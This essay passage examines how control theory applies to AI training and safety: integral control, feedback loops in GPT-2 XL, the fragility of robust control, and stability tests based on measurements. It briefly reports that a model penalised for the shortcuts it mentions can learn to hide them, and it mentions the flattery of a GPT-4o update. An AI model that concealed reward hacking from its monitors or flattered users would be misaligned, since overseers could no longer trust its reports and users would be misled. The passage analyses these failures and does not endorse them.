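Training most resembles the governor in its equations. Simon and colleagues point out that a developer can record every weight and slope, so training is hard to analyze because it is complex, not because anything is hidden. Recht (2026), in *Advanced Simplicity*, starts from *On Governors* and describes gradient descent as "literally integral control", because each weight's total change is proportional to the sum of all its slopes so far. The weight can therefore rest only where the slope is zero, just as Jenkin's ring could rest only at the normal speed. Recht adds that control theorists and optimization theorists use essentially the same analysis and were often the same people.

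A few numbers can sometimes summarize a model's billions of parameters. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the Price equation on a small artificial learner whose reward did not include a certain trait. The equation closely tracked the trait's average, but it needs new measurements at every step, so it accounts for each change as it happens and does not forecast a whole training run.

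Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe a prediction about whole language models. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each of its layers revises. In simplified equations for these layers, all the lists gradually become alike. To test this, researchers repeatedly fed the output of a model's last layer back into its first. The average difference in direction between the first token's list and the others fell to zero in both models they tried. When Rodríguez Abella and colleagues put an English sentence through one of them, GPT-2 XL, four times, it came out as "The" repeated over and over, so the loop was stable but its output was useless. Developers do not normally run a model this way, so the result explains a tendency of the design rather than a common failure.

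The set point is the hardest condition to meet outside training. A reader of the self-improvement essay argued that developers have only a vague idea of what an aligned model would be, and no reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. With such a measure, they could train the model to reduce the distance and would need little control theory. Another reader doubted that disturbances would stay small, since a slight change to an AI system can change its behavior a lot.

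The essay's answer is that control does not require an accurate model of the system. Rough linear equations are enough near a good starting point, and successful control keeps the system in the region where they hold. Each correction must at least push in the right direction, but even this can fail. For example, when developers penalise an AI model for the shortcuts it mentions, the penalty can push it towards hiding them.

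### How much error a controller can tolerate

Perrier answers the objection about complexity by saying that control theory has methods designed for uncertain systems. The paper's example is a controller that adjusts a model's weights based on one noisy score, such as the toxicity of the model's answers. One part of the controller estimates the weights from the score, and another calculates the correction. Perrier describes the combination as minimizing the controller's expected penalty.

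However, one score cannot reveal the drift of several independent weights. Suppose the score depends on only one of two weights, and each training step changes the other by a random amount of about 0.01. After 10,000 steps, these changes typically add up to about 1, and the controller never corrects them.

The design can also be fragile when the score does contain enough information. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, recalls a famous example by the control theorist John Doyle. A version of it has two quantities, which obey

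dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu.

Here u is the correction and m is its true strength, which the designer assumes to be 1. For one choice of penalties, the best controller that measures both quantities exactly is u = −10(x₁ + x₂), which keeps the system stable for any m above 0.2. If the controller has only a noisy reading of x₁ and must estimate the rest, then with a matching choice of noise, the constant term of the characteristic equation is 101 − 100m. This is negative at m = 1.02, so a correction 2% stronger than expected makes the system unstable.

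Recht, who shared the 2017 award with Rahimi, concludes that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". He argues that robustness comes from engineering experience and years of simulation and pilot programmes. Designers can build tolerance for errors into the mathematics, but this makes the calculations harder and requires them to state in advance which errors they expect.

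That also limits Perrier's reply to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Perrier argues that the law affects every optimization method, and that robust control can plan for the worst case. But a worst case covers only the possibilities the designer included. For example, OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

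Control engineers who work on language models report similar limits. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews controllers that adjust a model's internal activity while it generates text. These controllers rely on linear approximations that hold only locally, and nobody has shown that they keep a model safe over long outputs. Many methods also fix the strength of the correction in advance, so they may correct too little to remove errors or so much that the model performs worse.

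### A test based on measurements

A test like Nyquist's would use measurements instead of equations for every part. For a traffic forecast, researchers could add a minute to the predicted journey time on randomly chosen days and measure how the actual time changed. If the actual time fell by 1.2 minutes, oscillations would grow under the simple forecasting rule described earlier. The researchers would not need to know why drivers reacted as they did, but they would have to exclude those days from the retraining data to keep the loop open.

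The test still needs a steady state, small disturbances and parts that do not change while it is under way. The time it takes is a serious difficulty. If a developer retrains a model once a year, one cycle of an oscillation that repeats every ten rounds takes a decade, and both the model and its users would change long before then. The number of measurements also grows with the square of the number of behaviours, so ten behaviours that can all affect one another require 100 separate responses to be measured.

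Researchers must also measure the right frequencies. Recht (2026), in *Small World Models*, cites an example by Åström of two systems that look alike in open loop but behave very differently under feedback. Suppose both systems have a gain of 100 and a lag of one second, but the second also has two lags of 0.025 seconds each. In open loop, their outputs after a sudden change in input are almost indistinguishable. With the loop closed, the first system settles, but the second oscillates with growing amplitude because its gain exceeds the stability limit of about 84 given by Routh's test. Recht doubts that such cases are common, but advises engineers to find out about any delay or noise between a command and its effect.

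This kind of test is therefore best suited to loops that repeat quickly and that researchers can safely interrupt. Conversation is one example. Researchers could compare users' replies to more and less agreeable chatbots within minutes, though a person's response might change as the conversation went on.

### Whether developers would use it

Maxwell's conditions took decades to reach most engineers, so a correct stability theory for trained AI might also be slow to change practice. But developers do adopt results that save them work, such as those on scaling learning rates. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training methods that use feedback to damp oscillations, and others that adjust the learning rate according to the loss. They say researchers have so far used only relatively simple control techniques in training.

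Safety controls have a less obvious benefit for the developer. One such control is a filter that removes words likely to push a text past a set toxicity limit. Nosrati and colleagues point out that several methods of this kind need extra computing power. A developer who fears that a rival will release a model first also has a reason to skip even easy checks if they take time.

One reader of the self-improvement essay agreed with its proposals but had little hope that they would be used. The reader wrote that people had been calling for such measures for more than 15 years, and that leading laboratories were still far from having them while predicting self-improving AI within one to three years. Perrier expects governments and regulators to need formal assurances before they can rely on AI, which would give developers another reason to produce them.

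Mill owners paid for steadier governors because they could see the speed of their own engines. AI developers can also easily see a ruined training run, and would probably welcome a theory that prevented one. They would be less willing to adopt a test that delayed a popular model because of harm to other people, and might use it only if a customer or regulator insisted.
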